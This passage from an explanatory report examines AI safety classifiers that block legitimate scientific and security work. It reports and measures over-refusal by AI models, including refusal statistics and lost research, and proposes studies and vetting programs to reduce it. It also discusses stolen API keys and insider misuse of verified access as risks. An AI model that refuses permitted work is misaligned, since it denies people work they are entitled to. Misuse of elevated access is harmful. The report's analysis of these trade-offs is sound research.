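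Repeated runs can also make the results look more certain than they are. Each model answered 47 benign prompts five times, for 235 trials. If those trials were independent, the 76.6% figure for Opus 4.7 would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But if a filter always makes the same decision on a given prompt, there are only 47 independent cases, and the margin is about 12 points.

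### A study that would measure the loss

In a better study, researchers would recruit scientists from several fields and ask them to record each task they want to give a model, before they know whether it will be blocked. These records would include tasks that scientists have stopped sending to Fable, which are missing from Anthropic's logs. The study should also cover different types of work, since refusal rates differed so much between structure prediction and enzyme design.

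Independent experts would then judge whether each task is legitimate and whether the developer's written rules allow it, without seeing the classifier's decision. Publishing both results would show how much legitimate work is blocked by classifier errors and how much by the rules themselves. The experts could make these judgments reliably only if the developer gave them the full rules.

Experts will not be able to label some tasks with confidence. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes cases in which Anthropic could not tell whether virologists had harmful intentions. The study should let experts answer "unclear" and report those tasks separately. At least two experts should label each task so that readers can see how often the experts disagree.

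The study also needs harmful requests that resemble the legitimate ones. Otherwise, a developer could get a perfect score by switching its classifiers off. Suppose researchers give an old and a new classifier the same 500 legitimate and 500 harmful tasks. If the old one blocks 200 legitimate tasks and 490 harmful ones, and the new one blocks 100 and 485, the update allows 100 more legitimate tasks but also 5 more harmful ones. The published reductions leave out this comparison. The researchers could keep the harmful prompts private, as Weidener and colleagues did with their 15 most dangerous ones.

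Each task should run several times, because a model's answers may vary and only some may trigger the classifier. The researchers should average the runs for each task before calculating the overall rate, so that five runs don't count as five tasks. They should also vary the general instructions that come with each prompt. In a smaller test with five models, Weidener and colleagues found that changing these instructions moved the refusal rates of the non-Claude models by 26.7 to 86.7 percentage points.

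The number of tasks depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a block rate p and a margin of error d, the number of independent cases needed for 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

If the true rate is about 5% and the study should estimate it to within 2 percentage points, then

n = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456

Each field needs a sample of this size, because an average across fields would hide the differences between them. A study of six fields would therefore need about 2,700 tasks. If two experts each spent ten minutes on every task, labeling would take about 152 hours of expert time per field, which is substantial but manageable for a frontier developer or a research funder.

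Measuring a higher block rate with the same margin of error takes more cases. At 40%, the study would need about 2,300 cases per field to get within 2 percentage points. A margin of 5 points would take about 370 and could be acceptable, because the difference between 38% and 42% is unlikely to change anyone's decision.

Tasks from the same scientist are not fully independent, since they often concern the same virus or protein. If each person supplies m tasks and the outcomes have a correlation of r, the required number grows by a factor of

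1 + (m − 1) × r

With 10 tasks per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the study would need about 1,280 tasks per field instead of 456. Recruiting many scientists who each supply a few tasks is therefore more efficient than collecting hundreds of tasks from one laboratory.

A block rate still doesn't show how much work is lost, because Opus may do a blocked task almost as well. Researchers could assign the same tasks at random to Fable with its safeguards and fallback, to Mythos without the safeguards for that field, and to Opus alone. Experts would grade the results without knowing which system produced them, and the researchers would record how long each task took. The difference between Mythos and Fable would be the loss caused by the safeguards. The Opus results would show how much of Fable's performance on blocked tasks a scientist could get from the cheaper model.

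Anthropic has published one such comparison, but for programming rather than science. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 completed 60.9% of tasks and Fable 5.1 completed 55.8%. Opus took over the tasks that Fable's classifiers flagged, so the safeguards may have reduced the number of completed tasks by about a twelfth, though some of the gap could be chance.

The loss could be larger in research that takes many steps. Weidener and colleagues point out that an automated protein design project may stop completely if the model refuses one step. Falling back to a weaker model can keep the project going, but that model's mistakes may carry over into every later step.

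Protein design would be a good field for the first trial because laboratories can check the results. Anthropic had two outside organizations test proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to 12 targets. Nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% typically in the field. Fable users can't get this help, but they may lose less than the full difference because Opus 5 might also beat the typical rate. A trial would have to give Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 the same targets and design tools, then count how many working proteins each produced.

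## Giving verified professionals wider access

A virologist planning a vaccine experiment and someone planning to weaponize the same virus can send a model the same prompt. A classifier that reads only the prompt has to treat them alike, however accurate it is. To help only the virologist, a developer has to know something about who is asking. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run trusted access programs, in which they check a user's identity and work, then relax some safeguards.

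### What vetting adds to the text

Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question about a virus, and 10 of them intend harm. Even the best classifier, using only the text, could only give each request a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If answering a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold formula given earlier puts the cutoff for blocking at about 0.01%, so the developer should block all 10,000 requests.

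Vetting changes the odds:

odds of harm after vetting = odds before × (share of harmful applicants approved / share of honest applicants approved)

If the developer approves 90% of honest applicants and 1% of harmful ones, an approved user has about a 0.001% chance of intending harm, and the developer can answer. If it instead approves 20% of harmful applicants, the chance rises to about 0.02%, and it should keep blocking even approved users. The break-even point is approving about 9% of harmful applicants. In this example, 999 honest people also fail the checks and still can't get an answer.

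AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked one morning. Although the work had not changed, Anthropic now knew who was doing it and approved the researcher's application that afternoon.

Identity checks should work better against criminals than against states. A ransomware gang would struggle to pass as an established security testing firm, but a state weapons program can apply through a real institute with real scientists. Some of those scientists may not know what their work is for, as in the Soviet Biopreparat program. Vetting is therefore weakest against the well-resourced teams that Anthropic worries about most in biology.

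### Anthropic's cyber program

Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with a single level of access to some Opus and Sonnet models. In October it introduced three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes in detail.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
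| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

Every tier covers Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. An independent bug hunter with a paid plan can therefore apply to use Mythos for defensive work, but not to develop exploits.

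Individuals must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs outside proof of its work, such as an accreditation or credit for a recent entry in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its testing services, employs two certified testers and supplies a redacted document from a recent job.

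Companies that test their own systems must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. This addresses whether the tester has permission, which a prompt doesn't show. However, the company makes only a general promise, so a tester could still aim the model at a system that nobody approved.

Approval covers only independent bug hunting and security work on an organization's own systems. A firm needs separate approval to work for clients, who may receive finished reports but may not prompt the model. Without this rule, someone who failed vetting could hire a verified firm and use its access.

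Some requests remain forbidden in every tier, including those for extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and physical damage. The program leaves the biology safeguards unchanged. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block some work that a user's tier allows.

The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, but Anthropic's description doesn't specify whether officials can veto one. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), members of Project Glasswing move to this tier without new approval for current models. Neither version gives the number of applicants admitted. The closest published figure is in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which mentions an earlier expansion of Glasswing to about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries.

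### The life sciences program

Anthropic built its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Approved scientists use Mythos with biology safeguards designed for professional research and development, while the safeguards for other domains stay in place. In September, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants and that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. With Mythos 5.2, Anthropic invited life sciences researchers to apply.

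In its announcements, Anthropic doesn't say how many scientists it has admitted, what evidence they have to provide or what research the professional safeguards still block. A virologist therefore has little idea how useful approval would be. The safeguards might allow work on a vaccine but block experiments on how the virus evades immunity, even though the vaccine may depend on those experiments.

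Anthropic has also offered a smaller route to access through its rare disease research grants. When it invited applications in July, it said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Applications closed on August 2.

### OpenAI's programs

AppSec Santa reports that OpenAI tightened its Trusted Access for Cyber program on April 30 by restricting GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, about two weeks after Anthropic opened its own program. The newsletter treats this as a sign that the industry agrees on the need for vetting. Two companies are a small sample, but they compete for the same customers, and each risked turning some away.

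OpenAI gives vetted defenders wider access to GPT-6 Astra through its Daybreak program. In the tests described earlier, one form of this access, Daybreak Blue, let Astra complete most of the exploit tasks that the ordinary safeguards block. Anthropic has published no similar comparison for its three tiers.

In biology, OpenAI bases access more on the institution. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their governance, biosafety and security controls before giving them a less restricted version of its services. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A small laboratory with excellent biosafety could still be ineligible because its university has no agreement with OpenAI.

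### How a small virology laboratory might apply

A hypothetical laboratory of six people at a small US university studies how a mosquito-borne virus enters cells, hoping to design a vaccine. Fable 5.2 passes most of their research questions to Opus 5. The head of the laboratory has already proved to Anthropic that she runs it, to get the company's discounted plan for scientists, which is open to principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions. But the plan only lowers the price of Claude and doesn't relax any safeguards.

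She signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal and looks for the life sciences program. If the program follows Anthropic's rules for cyber applicants, an owner or administrator of the account has to apply, and approval doesn't carry over to other accounts. If the laboratory uses a university-wide account, she would have to persuade the university's IT department to apply. If the laboratory has its own account, she may have to verify it with a legal name and registration number that belong to the university.

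The reviewers then have to judge the research. In the cyber program, Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. If it applies the same standard to scientists, a new laboratory with few publications could find it harder to qualify than a well-known one doing riskier work.

She may also have to wait. Anthropic aims to decide the simplest cyber applications in two days, but sets no target for those it reviews with the US government. The government also has a role in the life sciences program, so her wait could be closer to that for a jointly reviewed cyber application. Cyber applicants can't correct an application after submitting it, but they can apply again seven days after a refusal. While she waits, the laboratory can keep using Opus.

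Approval alone may not end the blocks. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an organization that uses the API has to assign its new access to a workspace, which is a group of users and projects within its account. For the cyber program, it can't choose the default workspace. A researcher who keeps working in the default workspace would still have her questions blocked, and might assume that the program doesn't cover her field.

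Approved cyber users wait about five more business days for Mythos on cloud services, and most Amazon Bedrock customers can't join yet because Bedrock doesn't support human review of flagged requests.

Finally, the laboratory has to pay for the model. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a project using 500 million input and 50 million output tokens would cost $6,000. Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits per project through its AI for Science program, but the credits for its rare disease grants covered only generally available models, so the laboratory can't assume that credits would pay for Mythos.

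### Stolen credentials and insiders

A verified account is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. In 2025 Anthropic said that someone could get help with a weapon by abusing trusted users' exemptions, though it considered this unlikely given its safeguards. It hired outside companies to search black markets for leaked API keys, especially those from exempted organizations. An API key is a long password that a program uses to reach the model, and anyone who copies it can use it.

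Anthropic currently requires cyber organizations to replace their API keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would work for about three and a half days on average. That is long enough to do damage, since Mythos once wrote an exploit in 31 minutes. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will stop allowing API keys in Defense Access, and its Console already requires users to turn them off in the two higher tiers. Programs can instead use temporary credentials from the organization's own login system.

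From that date, Defense Access will also require a login method that resists phishing. An attacker can set up a fake page and trick an employee into typing an ordinary login code there. A hardware security key prevents this because it responds only to the real site.

These measures don't stop an employee who misuses their own access. For the higher tiers, Anthropic requires background checks, limits the number of users and lets organizations add only members of the team named in the application. Administrators count toward the user limit, and if an organization exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone.

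Even if each organization has a small cap on users, the total number of users can be large. If 100 organizations each had 75 users and one in 5,000 users misused the model each year, there would be an average of 1.5 cases of misuse a year. The remaining classifiers and the monitoring of stored conversations therefore matter even after careful vetting.

Anthropic also relies partly on organizations' own statements that they have the required controls. Its software can check whether a key expires within seven days, but it can't check how thoroughly an employer investigated a new tester.

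### Foreign and small institutions

Anthropic says it might refuse an organization access to the cyber program because of the local legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to another use, or the risk that a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

These are reasonable concerns, but an applicant can do little about some of them. A hospital's security team can't change its country's laws, for example. The current rules don't require US residency for Defense Access, and Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organizations eligible in the US and abroad.

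If Anthropic had verified its users' identities, it could have kept serving Americans during the June suspension instead of taking both models offline for everyone. But identity records would also make it easier for a government to exclude foreigners in future.

Small organizations without a dedicated IT department have more trouble meeting many of the requirements. Specialized Access, for example, requires centrally managed devices and a single login system for all the organization's software. Few six-person laboratories run these themselves, though a large university may provide them.

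Some people had no way to apply. In *Cyber blocks*, a mid-2026 discussion on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a developer complained that Claude blocked most of his security prompts. Anthropic told him to request access through Cursor, but he found no way to do so there. He was told on the forum that enterprise teams would come first. Anthropic now accepts applications for Defense and Red Team Access from users of participating outside platforms.

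Anthropic could adapt its rules on client work to biology. A verified university or research center could run requests for small laboratories, have its own experts review the answers, and pass on the results. This would be slower than letting the laboratories use Mythos themselves and would depend on the center's willingness to help, but it could give some of the model's benefit to scientists who can't meet the security requirements.

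### Privacy and data retention

Applicants give up some privacy to get verified. When Anthropic revised its identity rules for consumers in June, Techzine reported that the company might store a scan of a person's ID, a photo or video, and a template of their facial features. Some jurisdictions treat such a template as biometric data, and it is harder to replace than a password if it leaks.

Many organizations are more concerned that Anthropic by default stores their work for 30 days to monitor safety. Anyone who broke into these records could find and use the structure of a drug company's unpatented molecule, or a flaw that a security team hasn't fixed.

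Biologists may also see Anthropic as a competitor. In September, a Reuters article in Business Standard, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, reported that the company had built a laboratory for physical experiments. Anthropic had announced in June that it would start drug programs, but a spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. The article gives no evidence that Anthropic uses customers' retained data in its own research, but a competing company might still hesitate to rely on a promise not to.

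Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't store their prompts and answers. Organizations with these agreements couldn't join the cyber program at first, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. Those with an exemption from the retention rules for Fable or Mythos can now join and keep that exemption for internal use.

Anthropic's longer-term answer is a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer's prompts and the model's answers go into cloud storage that the customer controls, where automated monitoring checks them for misuse. If a flagged conversation needs human review, the customer's own staff do it by default. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers and that the system gives them the same privacy as zero data retention. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the fall, but the system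 was not yet generally available when Mythos 5.2 came out.

The system protects confidential work better than storing records at Anthropic would, but it may weaken protection against misuse by insiders. If a laboratory's director misuses the model, a reviewer who works for the director may hesitate to report it. Anthropic could reduce this risk by requiring a review team outside the laboratory, or by having the monitor notify Anthropic of serious flags without revealing the text. Keeping each customer's records separate could also make it harder to notice someone who splits an attack across organizations.

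### Evidence that a program works

A count of approved users would show a program's size, but not whether it admits the right people. Developers could also publish the number of applications, approvals and refusals, and the typical wait, for each country and type of institution. If small universities waited three times as long as large companies, for example, outsiders could ask whether a difference in risk justified the longer wait.

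A developer could estimate how many harmful applicants get through by commissioning fake applications without telling its reviewers. In the earlier example, vetting was worthwhile only if the developer approved fewer than about 9% of harmful applicants. If reviewers rejected all of 33 fake applications, the rule of three would put the likely upper limit on the approval rate at about 9%. But the developer would learn little about whether its reviewers would catch a state applying through a real laboratory, because the testers' laboratories would be invented.

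Independent experts could check for mistaken refusals by judging a sample of real applications for access without knowing the developer's decisions. The sample should include applicants who gave up partway. The developer could also report confirmed misuse by verified users, though this would leave out undetected cases.

Whether a program restores useful work depends on more than its approval rate. If 30% of the scientists who need access apply, the developer approves 80% of them, and the model then completes 90% of the work it used to block, the program restores

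0.30 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 21.6%

of the lost work. Raising the approval rate to 100% would bring this only to 27%, while doubling the number of applicants would bring it to about 43%. A developer that measured only its existing members could easily overlook the larger gain.

If more qualified laboratories apply than Anthropic can admit at once, it could randomly choose which ones start first and put the rest on a waiting list. After three months, it could compare how much research the two groups had completed. This would be fairer than comparing well-funded early members with laboratories that were never likely to apply.

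Whether scientists need Mythos at all is also worth testing. On Anthropic's 24-hour protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%. For this kind of work, relaxing the biology safeguards on Opus 5.5 might help approved laboratories almost as much as giving them Mythos, and anyone who stole their credentials could do less harm.
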